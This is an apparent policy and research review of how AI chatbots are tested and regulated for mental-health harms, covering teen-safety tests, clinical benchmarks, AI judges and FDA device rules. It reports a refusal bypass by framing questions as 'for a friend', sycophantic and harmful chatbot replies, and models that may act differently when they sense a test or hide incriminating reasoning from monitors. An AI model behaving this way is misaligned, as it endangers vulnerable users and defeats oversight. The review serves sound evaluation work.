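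The policy brief from Stanford focuses on who evaluates the products. Its four authors, only one of whom works at Stanford, speak for themselves and not for their employers. They base their advice on tens of thousands of tests of commercial chatbots and on the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They call for independent evaluators and access for auditors. They also want governments to fund benchmarks built with clinicians' expertise, require reports on performance and safety protocols, and give therapeutic products a separate designation from general-purpose models. They don't specify when testing should happen in any of their nine recommendations, so an evaluator could satisfy all of them by examining a chatbot a year after launch.

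### A duty of care towards minors

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, would rely more on the courts. Its paper *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the analyst Allie Maloney, calls on Congress to impose a duty of care on companies that develop or deploy chatbots. Companies would have to take reasonable precautions, in both design and operation, against foreseeable harm to minors. They would show that they had met this duty by evaluating their products for risks to minors and publishing the results. If a child were harmed anyway, a court could consider whether the company had done enough.

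Maloney mainly argues against relying on voluntary commitments. Companies can drop a commitment when it gets in the way of growth, and teenagers can move to whichever chatbot has the fewest safeguards, whereas a law would bind careless companies too.

Maloney's leading example, Character.AI, also shows a weakness in relying on liability. The company agreed in January 2026 to settle five lawsuits from users' families, including two over teenagers' suicides. It filed for bankruptcy that October, and Disney opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. A company that expects to run out of money has less reason to fear damages, and a family that wins in court may find little left to collect. This is a reason to attach the evaluations to the duty of care, since they come before the harm. Maloney does not propose that a regulator approve the results.

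### Testers posing as teenagers

Much of the pressure for such laws comes from groups that test chatbots by pretending to be children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes a 2025 experiment with three invented 13-year-olds. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each child, on self-harm and suicide for the first, eating disorders for the second, and drugs and alcohol for the third. They sent each of the 60 prompts to ChatGPT's model 20 times through the API and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. According to Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of the full report, the figure for eating disorders was 66%.

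The researchers could often get past a refusal by claiming that the question was "for a friend". The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and reported, in an article carried by PBS, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity and then gave a detailed, personalized plan. OpenAI replied that it was still working on the chatbot.

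The 1,200 responses provide less evidence than 1,200 different prompts would, because they came from 60 prompts run 20 times each. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently the model answers it, but not how the model answers questions the researchers didn't think of. If every prompt always got the same kind of answer, the experiment would amount to 60 observations. The 53% is a share of answers to prompts designed to find failures, so it doesn't mean that half of what teenagers read on ChatGPT is harmful. Results from the API also may not match what a teenager sees in the app.

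Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT using accounts that testers had registered as belonging to 13- to 17-year-olds. Its Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) compares responses from before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Testers ran a set of prompts in July and early August, then repeated them on the same kinds of account after the launch, more than 4,000 prompts in all. Other changes to ChatGPT in those weeks could also have affected the comparison.

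Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that some safeguards worked. ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and it refused sexual role-play. These results look better than the 53% figure from a year earlier, but the two groups used different prompts, accessed the model in different ways and defined failure differently, so the contrast is weak evidence of progress.

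ChatGPT did worse at noticing when a teenager needed help. After the launch, it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought were warranted. The Youth AI Safety Institute requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures because a miss can be fatal, while a false alarm usually is not. ChatGPT fell below the threshold on three of the five most severe harms the institute tests for.

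Parental alerts produced the sharpest dispute. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), who works at Common Sense Media, describes a tester posing as a 13-year-old who talked about cutting herself for 15 minutes, and others who continued for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. More than a dozen newly linked accounts also produced no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, and the institute concluded that they depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is.

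OpenAI gave Fried another explanation. It said that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours, and that much of the testing took place before the link was complete. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that this made the findings "inaccurate". Both explanations fit what the testers saw, because the accounts that triggered alerts were old enough to have both a finished link and a long history. A tester could distinguish between them by linking a new account, waiting a day and only then mentioning suicide. Even if OpenAI is right, parents need to know that the alerts do not start at once.

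OpenAI's answer on missed crisis referrals is weaker. It said its larger-scale data showed that hotline information appeared more often to under-18s over the period. That could be because ChatGPT got better at spotting crises, or because more teenagers were in crisis. The institute measured the share of warranted referrals that ChatGPT missed, and a rise in the number of hotline messages does not contradict that figure.

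The two sides also disagree about what the age check should do. Testers who had registered as adults repeatedly told ChatGPT that they were 13, and it never moved them to the teen version. The institute counts that as a failure. OpenAI says it deliberately waits for several signals before moving a user, which can take up to two weeks, and gives the user some extra protection in the meantime. Both sides agree on what happened, so further testing will not settle the disagreement.

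In *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter*, the Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that full assessments are slow and that a researcher running a teen account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product". Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the institute's financial backers. The institute has rated Anthropic's Claude a moderate risk and ChatGPT-5 a high risk. It says that it keeps full editorial independence, and OpenAI's money at least did not buy a good rating for ChatGPT for Teens, which the institute judged harshly.

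The institute asked OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens and to keep minors off ChatGPT until it was safe for them. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media makes the wider case in *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (Reed, 2026), comparing the institute's work to crash-testing cars. Carmakers can fix faults found in crash tests before they sell the car, but the institute could test ChatGPT for Teens only after teenagers had it. PIRG and the Center for Countering Digital Hate could likewise test only public products. Outsiders cannot test a product before release unless the company gives them access, which is why the attorneys general asked for it.

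### Where the demands conflict

| Who is asking | Who would test | For what | Who would check | Would failure block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys General | The company and willing outsiders | Harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs | Independent auditors, with regulators able to review their work | Not stated; recall if the company cannot stem dangerous outputs |
| Hengesbach and Winters | The company | Safety, by no specified method | The public, through disclosure | Implied by their argument, absent from their recommendations |
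| American Psychological Association | Not stated | Safety and validity, by a standard for each category | The FDA, a new body or several agencies | Possibly, once researchers have defined conditions for deployment |
| American Medical Association | Not stated | Safety and efficacy, with extra testing for minors | Federal regulators | Yes, for diagnosing or treating mental health conditions |
| Stanford | Independent evaluators | Performance on benchmarks built with clinicians | Outside auditors | Not stated |
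| Americans for Responsible Innovation | The company | Foreseeable harm to minors | The public and the courts | No pass mark, but the company must take reasonable precautions |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | The institute | Crisis detection and other risks to minors | The institute | It asks the company to withdraw the product from minors, but cannot compel it |

These proposals would treat the therapist character's plan for coming off Prozac very differently. Under the AMA's proposal, a chatbot could not offer such a plan unless a regulator had reviewed the chatbot, however well it scored on the company's own tests. Hengesbach and Winters would have Character.AI test for this kind of failure and disclose the results, after which it could apparently continue, at the risk of being sued. Maloney's duty of care would not apply, because the patient was an adult. Most of the people in the Human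 Line reports who said what had happened to them would probably also need a law that covers adults, since the lost jobs and hospital admissions they described suggest that few were children.

Regulatory review gives the public the strongest assurance but is hardest to apply to a general assistant. ChatGPT will discuss depression with anyone who brings it up. If that counts as treatment, OpenAI must either seek approval for a product that also writes computer code or make it refuse conversations that many distressed people say help them. If it does not, the rule does not cover the products people use most. Company-run tests avoid this problem and are quicker to repeat after an update, but the company chooses what to look for. Maloney suggests that a legal duty would probably have led OpenAI to catch the missed crisis referrals before launch. But OpenAI still disputes the findings, so it might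 equally have assessed the product by its own measures, found it acceptable and launched it when it did.

The groups also differ over how safe products must be. The attorneys general want tests that ensure harmful outputs do not occur, while the Youth AI Safety Institute accepts a miss rate of up to 5% for clear crisis disclosures. Only the institute's standard sets a numerical target. But it does not penalize excessive caution, since a chatbot that displayed a hotline after every sad remark would pass.

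Demands for safety and privacy can conflict, even when they come from the same group. The AMA wants companies to limit how much sensitive conversation they collect and keep, but also to monitor safety and report adverse events. The attorneys general want companies to notify users who have received harmful outputs. Both the monitoring and the notices require companies to examine conversations, including those of people who turned to a chatbot to keep something private.

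## How can a chatbot be tested for health harms, and what do the tests miss?

Most groups that want tests before release let someone else choose the method. A company could grade a model's replies to written cases, have another AI program play a patient, pay clinicians to look for weaknesses, watch real people use the product, or run a clinical trial. Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat after every update. Studies with people take longer and can expose volunteers to harm, but they show what users type and what they do with the answer.

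### Grading one reply at a time

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests a model on 5,000 conversations about health. Each ends with a user's message, and the model writes the next reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI developed the conversations with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and they cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Few are records of real patients, and *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test for Chinese clinical cases, notes that AI models generated most of them.

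The doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion tests one expectation, such as factual accuracy or sending the user to a doctor when necessary (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025), and is worth between −10 and +10 points. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the positive points available.

Suppose a user with a sudden, severe headache asks what to take. HealthBench's criteria might award 10 points for urging emergency care, 7 for asking about other symptoms, 5 for explaining the urgency and 4 for plain language, and deduct 8 for recommending a drug that can worsen bleeding. A reply that does the four good things but also recommends the drug scores 18 of 26 points, or 69%. A reply that recommends no drug but doesn't explain the urgency and uses jargon scores 17 points, or 65%. The dangerous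 reply scores higher, so a safety rule based on HealthBench would need a separate limit on harmful content.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores out of 100, adjusted for the length of the replies:

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult cases) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
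| HealthBench Consensus (34 widely shared criteria) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' own uses) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Long replies tend to meet more criteria, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points on the main test for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies. The adjustment is sensible, but it puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of GPT-5.5, which would otherwise lead by 58.4 to 56.9. OpenAI also corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores 19 days after releasing the model, because it had set up the original evaluation wrongly.

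OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where small differences between the best models no longer mean much. Disagreement among doctors is one likely reason. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that neither the doctor judging nor the criterion applied explained 81.8% of the variation in doctors' verdicts. The choice of grader also affects scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a different AI grader, which agreed with doctors slightly more than doctors agreed with one another (0.698 against 0.672, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet it gave one model a Consensus score 6.4 points lower than the GPT-4.1 grader did.

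Testers can apply the same criteria to a finished product. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used them to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. But a test of one reply misses problems that emerge only over the course of a conversation.

### Letting an AI program play the patient

VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Staff at Spring Health, a mental health company, led its development, and *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. The test has 100 invented users: 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and 10 at no risk. An AI model plays each user in two conversations of up to 30 turns. Another model reads each transcript and answers up to 35 questions in a fixed order, starting with those about the most serious failures. It then rates whether the chatbot detected the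 risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive and stayed within the limits of an AI. Testing one chatbot costs about $220.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an earlier version of the test using 90 conversations between ten invented users and GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. According to the AI judge, the chatbots failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or in danger in half of the conversations, and shared information about possible suicide methods in two.

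SIM-VAIL, the framework presented in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, tests for replies that seem supportive but reinforce an illness. It pairs five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a false belief or permission for a risky plan. The researchers instructed a simulated user to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. An AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

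Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning replies, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder drew the fewest. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, though Grok was an exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, while Grok 4 had the highest.

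The researchers then took a set of conversations, replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each with a calmer one, and let the conversations continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least the next five turns. Developers can therefore find where to intervene by scoring every turn, but not by giving the whole conversation a single grade. One of the researchers works for Microsoft, which funded the clinicians' ratings. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

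*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) covers more harms and many more models. Its 200 simulated patients bring up suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, sometimes several at once, while 40 present no risk. Conversations last up to 20 turns, and an AI judge scores them on 47 items. The researchers tested 33 models in 125 configurations, each combining a model with particular system instructions and a reasoning setting.

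Overall scores ranged from 81.19 to 98.96 out of 100, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest. On a narrower measure of handling risk, Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 96.11, and the weakest configuration scored 52.39. Nearly all the configurations recognized danger, averaging 99.8 for clinical judgement. Their scores varied far more, from 22.1 to 93.1, for exploring that danger by asking about triggers, urgency and sources of support. A chatbot can sound caring throughout a conversation without ever asking for the information a clinician would need.

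K-Bench also gives a reason to test the exact product, not just the model underneath it. Instructions to act as a warm source of emotional support lowered the risk score in 37 of 61 matched comparisons and raised it in 24. One weak model gained 17.91 points. So the maker of Osier, the hypothetical companion app, could not tell from the rented model's score whether the app's warm persona had made it safer or more dangerous.

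A chatbot's test results can also depend on its reasoning setting. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI rated 88.3% of GPT-5.1's replies acceptable in its fast mode but only 68.4% in its slower "thinking" mode. The figures for GPT-5.2 were 99.5% and 91.5%. OpenAI has since said that it runs such tests at the lowest reasoning setting because that covers the vast majority of usage. The chatbot may behave differently for people who choose a higher setting.

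### How good are the AI judges?

| | VERA-MH | SIM-VAIL | K-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 100 | 30 | 200 |
| Longest conversation | 30 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
| Clinicians' agreement with one another | 0.77 | 0.41 | 89.4% |
| AI judge's agreement with clinicians | 0.81 | 0.49 | 94.2% |
| Test materials | Public | Public | Private |

The agreement figures use a different measure in each column, so they cannot be used to rank the tests' judges. In every column, the AI judge appears to agree with clinicians better than clinicians agree with one another. For VERA-MH and K-Bench, much of that advantage may arise because the researchers compared clinicians in pairs but compared the judge with the clinicians' consensus, which is less erratic than any one clinician's ratings.

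If three clinicians each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, any two of them will agree on 82% of the questions. A fourth clinician who is no better than the others will agree with the majority of the three on about 88%. This six-point gap comes from comparing the fourth clinician with a majority, not from extra skill, and it is larger than the AI judge's advantage in K-Bench. When Bentley and colleagues counted their AI judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. That is high enough for an AI judge to be useful, but it does not make the judge better than a clinician.

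AI judges can also agree with clinicians overall and still miss dangers. The four that Bentley and colleagues tried caught between 77% and 85% of the clinicians' "high potential for harm" ratings. When two clinicians disagreed with each other, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

Using several AI judges helps only with mistakes they don't share. In SIM-VAIL, scores from Anthropic and OpenAI judges correlated at 0.91, while the turn-by-turn judge's scores correlated with clinicians' at only 0.49. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 0.91 is for whole conversations and a broader score, but the models may well make some of the same mistakes.

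Whether a model passes can also depend on which judge scores it. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used SIM-VAIL to compare Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, with nine general models. Lower scores are better, and the median general model scored 4.48 with one judge and 5.47 with another. If a law had set the limit at 5, that model would have passed with the first judge and failed with the second. Ash scored better than the median with both judges.

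### Experts who look for weaknesses

Clinicians can also test a chatbot themselves through adversarial testing, or red teaming. The company first defines which replies would be unacceptable, and testers then try to provoke one, changing their approach as the conversation develops. An experienced psychiatrist might mention a missed dose in passing or return to a subject after a refusal, and can recognize a bad reply that no scoring guide anticipated. But the work is slow and hard to standardize, and testers may reuse the same few tactics. It also can't measure how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use, because testers search for failures instead of sampling ordinary conversations.

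Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, automated evaluations and a trial with users favoured it. Some expert testers found the model slightly off and noticed a change in its tone, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, though that work was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI released the update because the data were favourable, despite a vague unease about it. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

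The user comparisons were a poor check because they measured whether users liked the update, and OpenAI had already trained it partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. People often like flattery, so a more flattering model could do well in both training and testing. The experts were the only independent check, and they had no agreed way to decide whether an update that seemed "slightly off" should be delayed. Because OpenAI did test the update before release, a law that required only testing would have changed nothing.

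### What changes when real people use the chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), a study led from Oxford, tested models with and without human users. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to find information however they normally would. Participants worked through medical scenarios, deciding what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek.

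On their own, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, compared with under 44.2% for their users. On both measures, people with a chatbot did no better than people without one.

Participants often left out important details, and they did not always pick the right suggestion from the several a model offered. Small differences in wording could also change a model's advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

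Tests with simulated patients can miss problems, just as exam-style questions can. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI programs, the simulated conversations did not predict the failures that occurred with people. A simulated patient tends to describe its symptoms fully and read the whole answer. The participants were acting out written scenarios, though, and someone who is really ill knows more about their own symptoms and has more reason to read carefully. All three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the gap between how a model performs alone and how it performs with people could now be smaller. But a company cannot measure that gap by testing the model alone.

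Watching people use a product for their own problems is more realistic. Hull and colleagues followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used Ash, some for as long as 12 months. Symptoms fell substantially on average by the tenth week, although 57.2% of participants were in a group the researchers classed as non-responders. The study had no control group, so it cannot show how many would have improved without Ash. It also left out anyone who did not complete a follow-up questionnaire, which could include people who quit after a bad experience.

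The study is less informative about safety for the people at greatest risk, because it excluded those with active suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders or severe addiction. Excluding them was a reasonable way to protect participants, but a general assistant doesn't screen out such users, and many of the worst reported cases involve them. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

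A randomized clinical trial would supply the missing comparison by assigning some participants to the chatbot and others to usual care or another activity. Researchers would choose the outcomes in advance and record adverse events in both groups. For medical products, the FDA's idea of a competency assessment would put benchmark testing before clinical evidence of this kind.

### How much does a clean result prove?

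Suppose a tester runs *n* independent conversations and sees no failures. If the chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of such conversations, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is very close to 3/*n* for large *n*.

If a chatbot completes 3,000 test conversations without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be zero, but the test cannot rule out 1,000 failures in a million similar conversations. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent while using ChatGPT. If a chatbot failed 1 in 1,000 of them, it would fail 1,200 people a week.

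A tester would need 300,000 clean conversations to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000. At about $1.10 per conversation with VERA-MH, that would cost roughly $330,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

Independent tests are harder to get, because repeats add little, as with the 60 prompts that the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent 20 times each. Suppose the 3,000 conversations came from 100 simulated users, each repeated 30 times. In the extreme case, where every repeat with the same user gives the same result, the tester has only 100 independent tests and the bound is 3%. Ash's makers had a similar problem when they generated 100 replies to each of ten prompts. They reported a pass rate of 87.7%, with a margin of about two points either way. That margin fits 1,000 independent replies, but a different ten prompts might have changed the result by much more.

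The Ash study is also a real example of a test with zero failures. The app's filters flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians confirmed that the app had handled all 76 correctly. Reviewers then checked a random sample of 1,200 sessions for crises that the filters had missed and found none. The bound is therefore 3/1,200, or 0.25%, which allows for about 19 missed crises across all the sessions. If the filters did miss 19, they caught 76 of 95 crises, or 80%. The evidence about new users is weaker still, because at most 299 people produced these sessions. If missed crises depend mainly on how a person expresses distress, the bound is at least 3/299, or 1% of people.

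A clean result is even weaker evidence if the judge misses some failures. If the judge detects only 80% of them, 3,000 conversations without a flagged failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000.

A tester also has to decide whether to score each message or each conversation. For its simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with its policies. If 99% of messages comply and failures are independent, about 18% of conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one violation. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure, but the share of messages that comply will usually be higher than the share of conversations without a violation.

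These calculations apply only to conversations like those in the test. OpenAI chooses hard cases and warns that the error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. A chatbot that passes hard tests may be very reliable with typical users and still fail in a situation that nobody thought to include.

### Tests that a model recognizes or has already seen

A chatbot may also behave better when it detects signs of a test. OpenAI searches its models' written reasoning for passages about how they will be graded or monitored, and it acknowledges that such awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. The search may miss some cases, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

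SIM-VAIL found no conversation in which a chatbot recognized that it was being tested, but a chatbot could notice a clue without mentioning it. The simulated users in VERA-MH gave some possible clues, as clinicians rated their communication only "somewhat realistic" and noticed repetition. In most conversations, the simulated users also failed to show the intended degree of openness, so the test may have included too few users who hide their distress.

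Vowels and colleagues checked realism differently, by comparing the language of their simulated patients with the language in 50 conversations between real people and a chatbot. The two overlapped substantially. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison cannot show that K-Bench's suicidal patients are realistic.

VERA-MH's 100 invented users and scoring guide are public, so outsiders can criticize them and small companies can use the test. But a developer can also train a chatbot to handle those users well. The conversations differ on every run, so memorizing them is less useful, but Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could still tailor a model to the test or publish only its best results.

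Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's patients, scoring examples and transcripts private for this reason. As a result, outsiders have to take more of the method on trust, and two of the researchers developed it while at Kivira Health, a company. The cases also become less secret with use, because testing a commercial model through its API sends the patient's side of each conversation to the company that runs the model. A regulator that relied on secret cases would have to keep writing new ones.

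### Harm that builds over weeks

The longest of these tests ends after at most 60 messages, counting two per turn. The therapist character proposed a plan for coming off Prozac at around the 97th message, and the psychiatrist character gave way at about the 149th. VERA-MH's simulated users can also leave when they think they will get nothing more from the chatbot, and many did so in apparent frustration. Someone who is becoming attached to a chatbot or absorbed in a delusion may instead keep talking.

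VERA-MH starts every conversation afresh and K-Bench covers a single session, so neither tests the effects of several weeks of use. Longer conversations would be easy to add, but they would not reproduce what happens between conversations. A real user may sleep badly or argue with a relative, then return to a chatbot that may have stored what they said the night before. Researchers could give a simulated user a memory and a month of invented events, but they would have to decide in advance how the chatbot's replies affected the user's sleep, relationships and beliefs, which is what the test is meant to discover.

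Testing with real users avoids that circularity but takes time. In the Ash study, 99% of participants used the chatbot in the first two weeks, and 35% used it in the second half of the year. A company that waited twelve months for such results would often have replaced the model by then.

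## When does United States medical device law require tests before sale?

In the United States, a company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression generally needs FDA permission and has to support its application with tests. A company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant usually needs neither permission nor tests, even if the chatbot gives much the same replies, mainly because the company doesn't offer it as a treatment.

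### What makes software a medical device?

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article whose maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Software can meet this definition on its own or as part of a physical product. Examples from the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) include programs that measure tumours in medical images and apps that turn readings from a glucose monitor into personal guidance.

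An FDA regulation lets the agency infer a maker's intent from its advertising and other statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it. A disclaimer is therefore only part of the evidence. An app whose terms disclaim medical advice could still be a device if it opens with a depression questionnaire and then draws up a treatment plan.

In 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. The exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. It also covers some software that helps health professionals make decisions, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

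The FDA revised its guidance on both subjects in January 2026. The agency does not intend to examine whether low-risk products sold only for general wellness are devices. Such a product may claim to help with stress or sleep, but not to treat an anxiety disorder. The revised policy now also covers wearables that estimate blood pressure and similar measurements without piercing the skin, if the company offers the readings only for wellness.

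The FDA said it would not enforce device requirements against decision support software that gives a health professional a single recommendation, when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy does not cover chatbots that advise patients, because Congress limited the decision support exclusion to software for health professionals.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space in ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and wellness apps, ask about test results and prepare for appointments. The company said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". If that is its intended use, ChatGPT Health is not a medical device, and device law does not require OpenAI to test it before release.

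The FDA could challenge that position. Someone who shares abnormal liver results and asks what is wrong wants something close to a diagnosis, and OpenAI designed the product to receive such results. The conversation would also be hard to call lifestyle advice. In OpenAI's favour, the FDA does not treat books and search engines as devices, and people have long used them to look up their test results, although a book does not apply its contents to one reader's medical records.

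The agency has left this boundary vague. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, it acknowledged that some or all of the software that companies now use in healthcare may fall outside its device oversight. Covington points out that the agency did not explain which features would bring a product under that oversight.

### Three apps with the same reply

Suppose three apps, Alder, Rowan and Linden, run on the same model. A user tells each one, "I've felt low for weeks and can't sleep." All three ask a few questions, suggest a fixed bedtime and one enjoyable activity a day, and recommend seeing a doctor if the low mood continues.

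| App | Marketing claim | Probable legal status | Tests that device law requires before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Answers everyday questions | Not a device, because its maker claims no medical purpose | None |
| Rowan | Helps you sleep better and manage everyday stress | Excluded lifestyle software, or a low-risk wellness product that the FDA leaves alone | None |
| Linden | Treats major depression | A medical device | Those for its route to market, probably including a clinical trial |

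If Rowan's maker replaced "everyday stress" with "depression" in its advertisements, Rowan would probably become an unauthorized device, even if its code stayed the same. The FDA could also stop tolerating Rowan under its current advertising. The agency's wellness policy covers only low-risk products, and it might decide that a chatbot that often talks to suicidal people is not low-risk.

Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, is a real product in a position like Rowan's. The psychologist Thomas Hull spoke for Slingshot at the November 2025 meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee. According to the FDA's minutes, he wanted members to endorse treating wellness chatbots as low-risk under the existing rules, and said that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them. Yet Hull and colleagues have also measured how far depression and anxiety fell among Ash's users, as researchers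 would when evaluating a treatment. If Slingshot cited those results in advertising Ash, it could weaken its claim that Ash is a wellness product.

Sneha Dave of Generation Patient urged the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices because many teenagers and young adults with chronic conditions already use them for mental health support. Her proposal would give more weight to how people use a product than to what its maker says about it.

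### How much evidence does each route need?

The FDA divides devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). A device's class and whether a similar product is already on the market largely determine what its maker has to prove.

| Route | When it applies | Evidence before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from review | Most Class I devices and some in Class II | The maker submits no evidence for review, though other rules still apply |
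| 510(k) clearance | A sufficiently similar device is legally on the market | Proof that the new device is "substantially equivalent", usually from performance tests and sometimes from clinical data |
| De Novo classification | The device is new in kind but poses low or moderate risk | Evidence that, with suitable controls, the device is reasonably safe and effective, often including clinical data |
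| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, normally including clinical studies |

UpDoc's diabetes app went through the 510(k) process. Innolitics describes the app as having a conversational interface with a deterministic protocol underneath. That design probably made it easier to show that the app was equivalent to a device already on the market.

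A therapy chatbot is harder to compare with an older device. Its maker could argue that it is equivalent to an app that delivers fixed lessons in cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the committee that 510(k) review was inappropriate for these products, and she wanted randomized trials for the De Novo and premarket approval routes. Two chief executives complained at the same meeting that slow reviews and regulatory costs already made it hard for small companies to bring products to patients.

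The rules for digital therapies without AI already call for clinical trials, so a company that compared its chatbot with one of those products would probably need a trial even under 510(k). But the strength of its evidence would depend on the trial's design.

### A prescription chatbot for depression

The *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical case that the FDA gave the committee to consider. A patient with major depression has become tearful as life grows more stressful. The patient consistently refuses therapy but is willing to try software. The doctor prescribes a chatbot that mimics a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The chatbot is labelled as a treatment for major depression in people aged 22 or older who are not in therapy.

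Members thought such a product could bring earlier treatment to more people, especially in rural areas with few therapists. But they wanted a clinician to examine each patient first, because substance use or a metabolic illness can cause psychiatric symptoms. Patient and clinician would also need a plan in case the symptoms worsened.

The committee wanted evidence before sale that went beyond lower scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. Members asked for measures of how well patients function in daily life, patients' own reports, and the rate at which the chatbot misses signs of danger. They also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible, whereas the study of Ash excluded people with active suicidal thoughts. Testing would proceed in steps, starting under a clinician's supervision.

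Members doubted the value of waitlist controls, in which the comparison group waits for treatment. Suppose PHQ-9 scores, which run from 0 to 27, fall by 2 points among people on a waiting list, by 5 among people who talk to a friendly program that offers no therapy, and by 6 among people who use the therapy chatbot. The chatbot would appear to lower scores by 4 points more than waiting, but by only 1 point more than the friendly program. Most of its apparent benefit would come from attention or from expecting to feel better.

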